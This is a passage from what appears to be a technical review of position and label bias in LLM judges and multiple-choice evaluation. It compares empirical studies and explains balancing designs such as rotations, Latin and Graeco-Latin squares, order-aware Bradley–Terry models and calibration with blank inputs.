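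Deleting the letters also changed how the researchers scored the open models. With letters, they compared the probabilities of four single tokens. Without them, they compared the probabilities of whole options, adjusted for length. Some of the drop in bias may come from this change. *SCOPE* (2025) also removed the labels for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU while keeping the order fixed, and its measure of uneven selection barely changed, from 0.0015 to 0.0014. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the measure rose from 0.0004 to 0.0011. *SCOPE* used a different statistic, so the two results for GPT-3.5-turbo don't directly contradict each other, but they make it harder to attribute most of the bias to the letters.

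A survey experiment used a cleaner design, randomising labels and places independently. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to models from the GPT-2, GPT Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA families. The question about a person's sex had four versions, since "male" could come first or second and be labelled A or B in either place. For each model and question, the researchers collected 3,000 sets of answer probabilities under random arrangements, then tested whether the places and the labels each received even shares.

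Models showed both preferences on most questions. The label preference was more common and persisted in models of all sizes, whereas the slot preference weakened as models grew. The researchers suspected that models favoured "A" partly because it is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, an even more common first word, the small models switched from favouring A to favouring I. Some of a model's apparent preference among answers therefore comes from its estimate of how English text is likely to begin.

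Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next used letters that rarely stand alone at the start of a sentence, such as R, S, N and L. The label preference became somewhat less common, but the slot preference became much more common, in large models as well as small ones. They infer that models rely more on order when no label gives them a strong signal. If so, a slot preference measured with one set of labels may not hold with another, and replacing a letter that causes bias may shift the bias to the slot.

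### Evidence that the place matters more

Ovcharov's results suggest the opposite. Ovcharov mainly wanted to measure how often models can pick the right answer to a legal question without seeing the question, because the wrong options don't sound like real law. A model that favours one slot would distort this measurement by scoring well whenever the right answer was there. So, for 400 items, Ovcharov put the right answer in each of the four slots in turn and kept the wrong options in the same relative order.

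If a model ignored the options' content, its accuracy when the answer was in a given slot would equal the share of the time it chose that slot. Those shares add up to 1, so its accuracies across the four slots would too. Nova Pro's accuracies added up to 1.09, close to that total. Claude Sonnet 4.6's added up to 1.43 and GPT-5.6's to 2.01, so both used the content. Sonnet was also heavily biased towards the last slot, which it chose 45% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the first. Its accuracy rose from 12% when the right answer came first to 65% when it came last. GPT-5.6 scored about 50% wherever the answer was.

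The letters stayed in order throughout that test, so the first option was always labelled A, and Sonnet may have been avoiding the letter rather than the position. Ovcharov therefore ran the items with three sets of labels: Latin letters, Cyrillic letters and digits.

| | Latin A–D | Cyrillic А–Г | Digits 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, first slot | 9.2% | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, last slot | 41.5% | 47.7% | 31.0% |
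| Nova Pro, first slot | 18.0% | 14.7% | 18.2% |

Removing the token "A" hardly changed Sonnet's first-slot share, which suggests that the bias did not come from that token. The last-slot share did change, by up to 17 points, so the labels had some influence. Ovcharov concludes that the bias on these items is "positional first and token-dependent second".

This is good evidence against a preference for one particular character, but weaker evidence for a pure slot preference, because Ovcharov replaced the labels without ever shuffling them. The top option was always labelled A, its Cyrillic counterpart or 1, each of which begins a familiar series. A model that avoids whichever label begins a series would produce the same table as one that avoids the first slot. Placing "1" halfway down the list would distinguish the two explanations.

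### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, which is why none of them settles the matter for the others.

| Study | What changed | Models | How the choice was read | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* | Letters shuffled or deleted | 20, including LLaMA and GPT-3.5-turbo | Mostly token probabilities | Label |
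| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | Letters and slots randomised separately | Five older families, from GPT-2 to LLaMA | Token probabilities | Label |
| Rozado | Slots swapped, with names or with A and B | 22, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Written explanations | Slot |
| Ovcharov | Whole series of labels replaced | Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6, Nova Pro | Written replies | Slot |

Differences in how the choice is read may explain some of the disagreement between these findings, but can't fully explain it. Extra probability on the token "A" directly affects a measurement of token probabilities, whereas one of Rozado's models wrote a discussion of two CVs before its choice was known. Yet Sonnet 4.6 answered Ovcharov's prompts in about four tokens, with no room for discussion, and still showed the same bias against the first slot under every set of labels. The age of the models may matter more,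 since the evidence for labels comes from models that developers have long since replaced, many of which were never trained to follow instructions.

The studies also used different tasks. Exam questions give a capable model a strong reason to choose one option. Ovcharov hid the question, Rozado's CVs were closely matched, and a census question about a person the model knows nothing about has no right answer, so in these three studies the way the options were presented could more easily decide the outcome.

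Models also differ on the same task. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) had models compare pairs of answers and found that the label affected GPT-4o more than the slot did, while the slot had more effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which tended to choose the later one. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports both effects in GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The size of the effects depended on how the question was framed and whether the model had to justify its answer. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, still lists whether models respond to the label or the slot as one of the field's contested questions.

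The most useful recent comparison is another experiment by Satla and Nagaraj, who put 60 public reasoning questions to 41 model versions. They gave each version the original question, a copy with new labels in the same order, a copy with the options reordered but each keeping its label, and an exact repeat. The repeat measures how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. The table shows how many more answers per 100 questions changed with new labels or a new order than with the repeat.

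| Model versions | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 original versions, temperature 0 | 6.71 | 8.15 |
| 10 added versions, temperature 0 | 11.80 | 16.57 |
| 13 versions, no temperature set | 0.70 | 0.56 |

In the first two groups, changing the order and changing the labels both had an effect. Order had the larger effect, though the ranges of uncertainty overlap. In the third group, neither had much effect. The groups contain different models as well as different settings, so the difference between them isn't evidence about temperature. Each question also had only one new labelling and one new order. Even so, the table is more consistent with the mixed record than with any claim that the bias is really about labels or slots alone.

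Most of these changes would not show up in accuracy alone. GPT-4o got 39 of 50 objective questions right both before and after the relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed: five became wrong, five became right, and one went from one wrong answer to another. When the questions were repeated exactly, without relabelling, four answers changed.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. An evaluator who keeps the letters in order and rotates every candidate through every slot balances both preferences at once, and *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* corrects for them as a single quantity. The distinction does matter when a label is tied to a category, as "Candidate A" was tied to men, and when someone hopes to fix the bias by choosing better labels.

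### Are any labels neutral?

Rozado suggests that models may favour "Candidate A" because A comes before B, and recommends trying identifiers with no natural order. Satla and Nagaraj tested identifiers on 59 model versions, which gives some idea of how much that would help. They counted how often a model's choices among four labels were significantly uneven when every choice was acceptable.

| Type of label | Tests with uneven choices |
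|---|---|
| Arbitrary identifiers, such as ZK | 199 of 363 (55%) |
| Ordered labels, such as A1 | 245 of 309 (79%) |
| Familiar words, such as "risky" | 299 of 381 (78%) |

Arbitrary strings produced more even choices than the other label types, but the choices were still uneven in more than half the tests. Switching to them also does not remove the slot preference. In 477 of 711 tests, the models chose the first slot significantly more often (266 tests) or less often (211 tests) than a quarter of the time.

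Replacing letters with digits reduced the bias for GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU but did not remove it. Models also favour some numbers over others. When Satla and Nagaraj had models pick a random whole number between 1 and 10, the most common answer was 7 for 38 of the 43 versions. Picking a random number is not the same task as choosing among numbered candidates, but the result is a reason to be careful with a shortlist numbered from 1 to 10.

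Using real names as labels avoids a preference for particular letters but introduces the model's associations with each name. In Rozado's study, the preference for women's names was three times as large as the average preference for "Candidate A", and Yin and colleagues found preferences between names of the same gender. When Rozado added pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" to one of the two names, the models also favoured that applicant, choosing them 53.0% of the time.

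Removing the labels eliminates the preference for particular labels but can strengthen the preference for particular positions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) recorded where models put the correct answer when writing multiple-choice questions. Without option letters, the correct answer shifted towards the first position across models. Writing questions differs from choosing between candidates, but the result resembles what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw when they removed the letters with the strongest signal. Removing labels also lowered accuracy in the 2023 exam tests, by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When the prompt included five worked examples, accuracy rose slightly instead.

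Arbitrary strings look like the best labels to start with for most comparisons, provided the evaluator still moves them between candidates and records which candidate had which string. The Command model that chose RV 47 times out of 48 would have picked the same candidate nearly every time if that candidate had always been labelled RV.

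## How is a comparison balanced across every candidate?

If every candidate carries the label RV equally often and comes first equally often, a model's preference for that label or for the first slot can't favour one candidate. Permutation designs do this by showing the same candidates in several orders. They differ in how much compute they need and in whether they balance each comparison or only the average over a large set of comparisons.

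Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) built *JudgeSense* to test whether a judge gives the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. Its consistency score is the share of items on which the two verdicts agree. They report that an earlier version put the correct candidate first in every pair. Most judges scored a perfect 1.000, and a judge that always answered A looked the same as one that was always right. The new version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers A is right exactly half the time. Its consistency score would still be 1.000, since it answers A under both wordings, so only its accuracy reveals the problem.

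### Shuffling once or on every call

The easiest remedy is to shuffle each item's candidates once, when building the dataset. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *SATA-BENCH* for 1,604 questions that each have several correct answers. The shuffle spreads the correct answers over the letters, so a model gains little by favouring one letter. But each question then has a single fixed order, so a wrong option that lands in a favoured slot stays there for every model and every run.

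Shuffling also does not change the models' preferences. Even the least biased model Xu and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini, had a recall 6.3% below its average when the correct answer was labelled M. M is also the thirteenth option when the letters are in their usual order, so the bias may be against the position rather than the letter.

Shuffling the candidates anew on every call, as in the nuclear scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, balances their positions over many calls but can leave large imbalances over a few. If an evaluator compares three applicants in six shuffled calls, a given applicant has only a 33% chance of being listed first exactly twice, and a 9% chance of never being listed first. Over 600 calls, the share of calls that list an applicant first typically differs from a third by only about two percentage points. Random shuffling therefore suits a study with thousands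 of prompts much better than one with a handful.

Repeating a comparison in different orders takes many tokens when the candidates are long. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026), a model chooses among 15 résumés for one job. The average résumé is 1,214 tokens long and the average job advert 352, so a single prompt holds about 18,600 tokens. Putting every applicant in every slot once would take 15 prompts, or about 280,000 tokens.

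### Reversals, rotations and full permutations

Showing a pair in both orders balances it exactly. For longer lists, some evaluators run the original order and its reverse, as Ahnert and colleagues did with survey options. This gives every candidate the same average position, so it cancels a preference that rises or falls steadily down the list. It doesn't cancel a preference for the middle position, because in a list of three, the middle candidate never moves. GPT-4o-mini showed such a preference with weaker résumés.

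Cyclic rotation moves the top candidate to the bottom and repeats. Three candidates give the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. K candidates need K prompts, and each candidate occupies each slot exactly once. These orders form a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column.

Rotation keeps the same neighbours together, though. With ten candidates, Y comes directly after X in nine of the ten prompts, and no other candidate ever does. If X is so strong that it makes the next application look dull, only Y is put at a disadvantage.

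Adding the reverse of each rotation brings the total to 2K prompts and puts X above Y as often as Y above X. For three candidates, this produces all six possible orders. For four or more, some candidates are never next to each other. If the original order is W, X, Y, Z, for example, X is never next to Z.

An even number of candidates allows a better square at no extra cost:

```
W X Z Y
X Y W Z
Y Z X W
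Z W Y X
```

Here each candidate occupies each slot once and directly follows each of the others once. For any two candidates, each comes before the other in two of the four prompts. No single square has these properties for three, five or seven candidates, so the evaluator needs two squares, or 2K prompts for K candidates.

Running the comparison in all K! orders balances every effect that order could have, including effects of whole sequences. This is practical for three candidates and usually for four.

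| Design | Prompts for K candidates | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 10 | Balanced within one comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shuffle per item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Fresh shuffle per call | Any number | – | – | – | Slots, approximately |
| Every pair in both orders | K(K−1) | 6 | 12 | 90 | Slots within each pair |
| Rotation | K | 3 | 4 | 10 | Slots |
| Rotation plus reversal | 2K | 6 | 8 | 20 | Slots, and which of two candidates comes earlier |
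| All orders | K! | 6 | 24 | 3,628,800 | Everything about order |

### A Latin square over ten options

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tests which culture's advice models prefer. Rahman and Salam gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten answers written to suit ten groups of societies, such as Nordic Europe or Southern Asia. They balanced the order of the answers using a separate ten-by-ten Latin square for each of seven subject areas. They then counted how often each group's answers appeared in each slot. The balance was about 99.8%, on a scale where 0% means that each group's answers always appear in the same slot and 100% means perfect balance.

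The study recorded 36,977 valid choices, about one for each model and dilemma, so each model evidently saw each dilemma in only one order. The square balances the ten groups over the whole benchmark but not the ten answers to any one dilemma. This is enough to rank the groups, but not to tell which answer a model prefers in a particular dilemma.

The models still favoured the first slot. When they chose the Eastern European answer, it was in the first slot 15.5% of the time and in the eighth 6.4% of the time. Without a slot preference, each figure would be 10%. Models rarely chose this answer at all, so their chance of choosing it was about 8.7% when it was first and 3.6% when it was eighth. Answers from nine of the ten groups were chosen more often than expected in the first slot. The exception was Nordic Europe, the most popular group, whose answers were chosen most often in the fourth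 slot.

Rahman and Salam call these effects negligible because Cramér's V, a standard measure of association, was below 0.10 for every group, and they credit the Latin square. But the square, like Rozado's alternated labels, only spreads the benefit equally and leaves the models' preference unchanged. Their ranking of the groups is therefore fairly safe, even though moving an unpopular answer from eighth to first more than doubled its chances of being chosen.

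### Adding the labels

If the labels always run A, B, C down the page, rotating the candidates through every position gives each candidate each position and each label equally often. Measuring the model's position preference separately from its label preference takes four prompts for two candidates, because each order has to be tested with each assignment of labels.

| Prompt | First slot | Second slot |
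|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: X | B: Y |
| 2 | A: Y | B: X |
| 3 | B: X | A: Y |
| 4 | B: Y | A: X |

X and Y each appear once in all four combinations of slot and label. Prompts 1 and 2 are enough for a fair comparison, but using only prompts 1 and 4 would be unfair because X is labelled A in both.

For K candidates, the full version takes K² prompts, which is 9 for three candidates and 100 for ten. A Graeco-Latin square needs only K prompts. It overlays a Latin square of candidates on a Latin square of labels so that no candidate-label pairing occurs twice.

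| Prompt | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: X | B: Y | C: Z |
| 2 | C: Y | A: Z | B: X |
| 3 | B: Z | C: X | A: Y |

A Graeco-Latin square balances a comparison of K candidates over K prompts. Each candidate appears once in each slot and once with each label, and each label appears once in each slot. These squares exist for every K from 3 upwards except 6. With six candidates, an evaluator can instead rotate the candidates through the slots and draw a random label order for each prompt.

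The drawback of this saving is that only X is labelled A in the first slot across these three prompts. If a model gives the letter A an extra advantage in the first slot, only X benefits, and the design doesn't cancel the effect. Plain rotation with the letters in order does cancel it, because every candidate takes a turn as A in the first slot.

Du and Liu found this kind of dependence in hiring. They define a model's true preference for a résumé as its average preference over every order of the résumés and every order of the labels. For 15 résumés, that would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ prompts, so they sampled. To measure slot preference, they moved the one suitable résumé through all 15 slots, kept the other 14 in the same relative order, and drew one random label order for each job, so each slot had a mixture of labels over many jobs. To measure label preference, they gave the suitable résumé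 a capital letter and the others lower-case letters, so they could change the capital without changing any other label.

Du and Liu tested the effect of label order on ChatGLM3-6B, a small older model that they had trained to match résumés to jobs. With labels in alphabetical order, the model did very well when the suitable résumé came first. After they shuffled the labels, the first slot became one of its weaker positions, so most of the apparent advantage had come from the letter A. The best label was A in the first slot, D in the fourth and G in the seventh, which matches each letter's position in the alphabet. Du and Liu think the model had learned a spurious link between letters and positions.

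The L3TR method draws labels at random during training and encodes each résumé as though it came straight after the job advert. It also limits how much of one résumé the model can use when reading another. With shuffled labels, the gap between the best and worst slots fell from 0.208 to 0.014 on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1.

If the only goal is a fair comparison, rotating the candidates while keeping the letters in order is safer. A Graeco-Latin square is useful for estimating slot and label preferences with few runs, as long as the two preferences don't depend on each other.

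### The same wordings and fields for everyone

Candidates can also differ in the wording around them. For example, a template might describe two applicants and end with "Is Applicant X stronger than Applicant Y?" If the evaluator swaps only the order of the descriptions, the model is still always asked whether X is stronger. The evaluator also has to swap the names in the question, and if the study uses several wordings, every candidate has to appear in each of them.

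Bellibatlu and colleagues made a balancing mistake when they rebuilt their benchmark. They assigned pairs of wordings to items in a fixed rotation, while the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles lined up, so the wording revealed the answer. Under two of the templates, the labels split 75 to 25, and a judge that always gave the same answer would have appeared to strongly prefer one wording. The fault passed all their existing checks. They caught such faults by calculating the scores of rules that require no understanding of the content, such as "always answer A" or "pick the longer one".

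Order can also matter within the passage a question asks about. In *ESBBQ and CABBQ*, Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025) test models for social stereotypes in Spanish and Catalan, using short stories about two people from different groups. Their templates have fields called NAME1 and NAME2, and they generate every order of the two names that keeps the meaning. Combined with the different stories and questions, this produces at least 12 prompts per template. In each language, 323 templates became 27,320 prompts.

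In this test, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues put each possible answer into its own prompt and count the one with the highest probability as the model's choice. The answers therefore have no positions in a list, but every story mentions one person before the other, so the names still need permuting.

### What cancels in a balanced set

A simple model shows why balancing works. Suppose the score a language model gives candidate c, in slot s and with label l, is

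score = m_c + p_s + q_l

where m is the candidate's merit, p is a bonus for the slot and q is a bonus for the label. Merit here means how strongly the content attracts this particular model, which may not be how good the candidate is. The probability of choosing c is e^score divided by Z, the sum of e^score over all the candidates in the prompt. Taking logarithms gives

log P(c) = m_c + p_s + q_l − log Z

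Z varies between prompts but is the same for every candidate within a prompt. Over a balanced set of prompts, every candidate's average log P(c) includes the same slot bonuses, label bonuses and values of log Z. Subtracting one candidate's average from another's cancels these terms and leaves exactly m_c − m_d, the difference in merit, however large the bonuses are.

With two candidates, the calculation is easiest in log-odds. Suppose X is better by 0.5 and the first slot adds 1.0 to whichever candidate is in it. When X comes first, its log-odds are 1.5 and it wins with probability 0.818. When X comes second, they are −0.5 and the probability is 0.378.

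| How the evaluator combines the two orders | X's share |
|---|---|
| Average the log-odds, then convert to a probability | 0.622 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.598 |
| Take the likelier candidate in each order | 0.500 |

Only averaging the log-odds recovers the true gap of 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.622. Averaging the probabilities shrinks the gap, and a larger bonus shrinks it further. With a first-slot bonus of 3.0, the mean probability is only 0.523, while the mean log-odds still give 0.622. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that for a pair this shrinkage never puts the wrong candidate ahead. Hard choices remove the gap entirely, as does position lock, when a model returns the same letter in every order and each candidate gets an equal share.

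With three or more candidates, averaging probabilities over the rotations of an order can give equally good candidates different scores. Suppose X and Y are equally good, Z is nine times as attractive, and the three slots multiply a candidate's weight by 9, 3 and 1. In the order XYZ, the weights are 9, 3 and 9, so X wins with probability 9/21 and Y with 3/21. Over the three rotations, X averages 16.4% and Y 13.3%. X does better because it is first when Z is last, while Y is first when Z is second and harder to beat. Averaging log-probabilities over the rotations gives X and Y the same score, and so does averaging probabilities over all six orders.

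When an evaluator estimates the probabilities from repeated calls, the logarithm is undefined if a candidate never wins in one of the orders. A common fix is to add half a win to every count, but when there are few calls, the result depends on that adjustment. It's then simpler to average the shares over all orders, or over rotations and their reversals, and accept that the gaps between candidates will look too small.

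### When the slot bonus depends on the candidate

The derivation assumes that a slot gives every candidate the same bonus. Suppose X is better than Y by 0.5 in log-odds, but coming first adds 0.2 to X and 2.0 to Y. X's log-odds are then 0.7 when it comes first and −1.5 when Y does. The average is −0.4, which gives X a 40% chance of winning, even though X is better and the order is balanced.

In general, the average over two orders equals the merit gap plus half the difference between the two candidates' bonuses. The evaluator can't detect that difference from the two results, because any two results can be explained by a merit gap and a single bonus shared by both candidates. Repeating the same two prompts only makes the two results more precise.

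Some evidence suggests that real bonuses vary. Yin and colleagues found that models favoured the first slot among good options and a later slot among poor ones. If this also holds when a strong candidate meets a weak one, coming first helps the strong candidate and hurts the weak one, so the balanced average exaggerates the gap between them. This would distort a score but wouldn't change the winner.

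Rahman and Salam's results suggest the same thing. If coming first multiplied every answer's odds by the same factor, the factor that fits Eastern Europe would put about 14% of the Nordic choices in the first slot, but the actual figure was 11.4%. This check is rough because it pools 17 models and thousands of dilemmas, and the Nordic answer may have won many of those dilemmas too easily for order to matter.

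### Estimating the order effect instead

Sometimes the comparisons already exist and most of them ran in one order. A statistical model can then make up for some of the missing balance. The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise comparisons into a score for each candidate, by assuming that the log-odds of i beating j equal s_i − s_j. Cai and colleagues add a term for order:

log-odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + a·b

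Here a is 1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second. Like β in *BayesJudge*, b is the bonus for the first slot, with a separate value for each judge. The evaluator fits the model by finding the scores s and the b that make the recorded verdicts most likely, then ranks the candidates by s and ignores b.

This works only if b can be estimated separately from the scores. One pair shown in both orders is enough if the comparisons link all the candidates in a single network, because the estimate of b from that pair also applies to the other comparisons.

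Swapped pairs aren't always necessary to measure position bias. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y comes first against Z, and X comes first against Z. Adding the log-odds of the first two comparisons and subtracting those of the third cancels the candidates' scores and leaves b, the advantage of the first slot. The method fails if a company always lists its own product first against each rival and never compares the rivals with one another. The first slot's advantage then can't be distinguished from a better product, however much data is collected in the same layout.

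Cai and colleagues tested the model on more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges, which compared chatbot replies from three public collections in both orders. In one experiment, they took five judges that were especially sensitive to order and unbalanced the data so that only 5% of the comparisons had the swapped order. They then used the fitted scores to predict held-out human votes. Predictions from a fit that pooled the judges and ignored order became much worse, and they worsened further when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. The fits with an order term stayed stable in all three collections.

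These results are encouraging for anyone with a large, lopsided set of past comparisons. But using a single b per judge assumes, as the derivation did, that the bonus is the same for every candidate. Cai and colleagues list richer models of position as future work. An evaluator who relies on triangles like X, Y and Z depends especially on this assumption, because any failure of the scores to add up looks like an order effect. Running some pairs in both orders checks the assumption directly, since b should be about the same for each pair.

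## What does a template with blank or identical candidates reveal?

Running real pairs in both orders measures slot preference while the model is also weighing the candidates' content. Some evaluators instead remove meaningful differences between the candidates. A blank template leaves the candidate fields empty or fills them with meaningless text, and an identical-candidate template puts the same real text in every field. The content then gives no reason to choose, so if the model still favours one answer, the evaluator attributes the preference to the slot or the label.

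When the candidates are identical, their merits cancel in the scoring model from the previous section, so the language model chooses each slot with probability proportional to e^(p + q), where p is the slot's bonus and q is the label's. Suppose the librarian prompt contains the same application three times and the language model picks the three slots 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The first slot's bonus then exceeds the third's by ln(0.50/0.20), or about 0.92. If the letters always run A, B, C, that difference includes the letters' bonuses as well as the slots'.

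The calculation is useful only if a slot gives blank and real candidates the same bonus. Yin and colleagues found that slot preferences differed even between good and poor real candidates, so this assumption is doubtful.

### Contextual calibration

Researchers first used blank inputs to correct text classifiers. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 two short reviews, one labelled Negative and one labelled Positive, then put "N/A" where the next review would go. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly between the two labels, but GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to Positive.

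Their method, contextual calibration, is an early form of prior correction. It adjusts the model's probabilities p for a real input as follows:

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p_cf holds the probabilities for the content-free input. W divides each answer's probability by its probability on that input, and softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order. The content-free input itself then gets equal probabilities for every answer. If a real review gets 60% Positive and 40% Negative, the divided values are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the prediction changes to Negative.

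Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's outputs for three blank inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a masked word. Correcting for this average raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points. They also found that the outputs for blank inputs changed with the examples, their order and the format of the prompt, so an evaluator has to measure them on the exact template in use.

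### Blanks that aren't neutral

Later work found that "N/A" can push a model towards an answer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that correcting the older model GPT-J with "N/A" biased it towards Positive on sentiment tasks. This would happen if "N/A" itself made Negative slightly more likely, because dividing by the probabilities measured with "N/A" would then lower Negative too much.

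One proposed method fills the field with random words from the task's own texts, as many as an average input contains, and averages the model's probabilities over 20 such fillings. The table shows average macro-F1 scores on three tasks that classify tweets as hateful, ironic or offensive, without worked examples in the prompt. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and weights each class equally.

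| Model | No correction | "N/A" correction | Random words from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |

The result depended heavily on which words filled the blank. Given random English words, GPT-J favoured neither "hate" nor "neutral", but given random words from the hate-speech tweets, it put 95% on "hate". This problem is probably smaller for candidate comparisons, because the words in job applications, for example, aren't associated with the letter A.

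Blank inputs can mislead in tasks with two texts, which are closer to comparing candidates than tasks with one. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both fields, the model leaned towards "entailment", meaning yes, and the researchers think it treated the fields as matching text. A judge given two blank candidates may also respond to the match instead of guessing. Random words didn't solve the problem either, and the researchers suspect that models find spurious connections between them. They instead average the model's probabilities over a batch of real inputs. PriDe, a method for multiple-choice questions, also estimates the model's preference from real items.

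Reif and Schwartz (2024) ran the broadest test, in *Beyond Performance*, on ten models and 279 tasks, including multiple-choice questions. They measured bias partly by how unevenly a model's accuracy was spread over the possible answers. Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made the bias substantially worse in models trained to follow instructions. The random-word version helped in many settings but mostly failed for those same models when the prompt included eight or more worked examples. The models were versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon, all now old, but today's LLM judges are also trained to follow instructions. An evaluator should check on real comparisons that dividing by a blank result helps before relying on it.

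### Placing the right answer where the model rarely looks

*SCOPE* leaves the model's probabilities alone and uses blanks to decide where the correct answer goes on a multiple-choice exam. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the model 1,000 times, "You must choose one. If you had to pick, which would it be?", followed by strings of random letters.
2. Calculate the share of replies p that picked each slot, adding a small constant to every count so that no share is zero.
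3. For each exam question, draw a slot for the correct answer with probability proportional to 1/p.
4. Put the wrong option closest in meaning to the correct answer somewhere else, favouring slots farther away, and fill the remaining slots at random.

The exam options have no labels, or all have the same dash as a label. This is meant to stop a model from scoring well because the correct answers happen to be in the slot it picks most often. Suppose a model answers without regard to the options' content and picks each of four slots with the probabilities below.

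| Slot | Model picks it (p) | 1/p | Correct answer is there (q) | Lucky hit (p × q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3.33 | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| Third | 0.2 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

The guesser scores 4 × 0.048 = 0.192. In general, with K slots, it scores K divided by the sum of the 1/p values, which is never more than 1/K.

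Spreading the correct answers evenly already solves the problem, though. Each slot then holds the correct answer with probability 1/K, and since the model's shares add up to 1, a guesser scores 1/K, here 0.25, whichever slots it prefers. Inverse placement lowers a guesser's score below chance, by a different amount for each model. On MMLU, the calculated score for guessing was 0.208 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 0.004 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

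*SCOPE* subtracts this guess rate from a model's F1 score, but that can make equally capable models look different. For example, two models might each answer 80% of the questions correctly without guessing and guess on the rest. If the same subtraction is applied to plain accuracy, a model with a guess rate of 0.208 scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.208 − 0.208, or about 0.63, while one with a guess rate of 0.004 scores about 0.80. Both would score 0.85 before any subtraction if the correct answers were evenly spread.

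Inverse placement also relies on the model guessing on real questions as it does on random strings. If the model in the table favoured the slots in the opposite order on real questions, its guesses would score 0.308, which is better than chance. Changing the number of options alone can shift the preference. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the first of four random strings, but one near the end when there were five.

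Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows that a model's slot preference on random strings may be a poor predictor of its answers to real questions. Its guess rate of 0.004 means that the correct answer was, on average, in a slot the model picked in only 0.4% of the blank runs. Yet it answered 404 of 500 MMLU questions correctly in all five repeats. Either the content outweighed a very strong slot preference, or most of that preference disappeared when the options had meaning.

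A pilot experiment in *SCOPE* gives a more useful estimate because it measured the preference on real questions. The researchers moved every correct answer to the slot the model had chosen least often on the exam. Accuracy fell from 67.0% to 53.3% for Claude 3 Haiku, but only from 63.3% to 61.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

The full method requires a known correct answer that can be moved between positions. An evaluator comparing three job applicants can run the blank prompts but can't carry out step 3, because there is no known correct answer.

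### An accuracy below guessing

*SCOPE* also reports that removing both the labels and the fixed order lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU to 0.238, below the 0.25 expected from guessing. GPT-3.5-turbo fell below 0.25 too in this pilot, and the other two models scored just above it.

| Model | Labels, fixed order | No labels, fixed order | Labels, random order | No labels, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
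| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63.0% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.6% | 67.1% | 64.6% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.9% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.0% | 61.8% | 62.3% | 26.4% |

*SCOPE* is wrong to interpret the last column as the models' real knowledge once slot and label preferences can no longer help them. With the options in random order, a model that chose purely by slot or letter would score about 25%, so Claude 3 Haiku's 64.6% in the third column must come mostly from the content, which is still there when the labels are removed.

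The main experiment in the same paper also contradicts the pilot. With the labels removed and the correct answers moved, Claude 3 Haiku still got 332 of 500 MMLU questions right in all five repeats. A scoring error more likely explains the pilot's result. If the program shuffled the options but marked each reply against the answer's original position, every model would score about 25% regardless of its ability. The pilot is therefore not evidence that models' exam scores come from slot preference.

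### Blank, identical and nearly equal texts

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on identical and blank candidates, counting duplicates of real text separately from fields that were empty or contained only spaces. They borrow the term "dark current", the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness, to describe a judge picking a winner between two exact duplicates. Zheng and colleagues had already used identical answers to check that judges return a tie.

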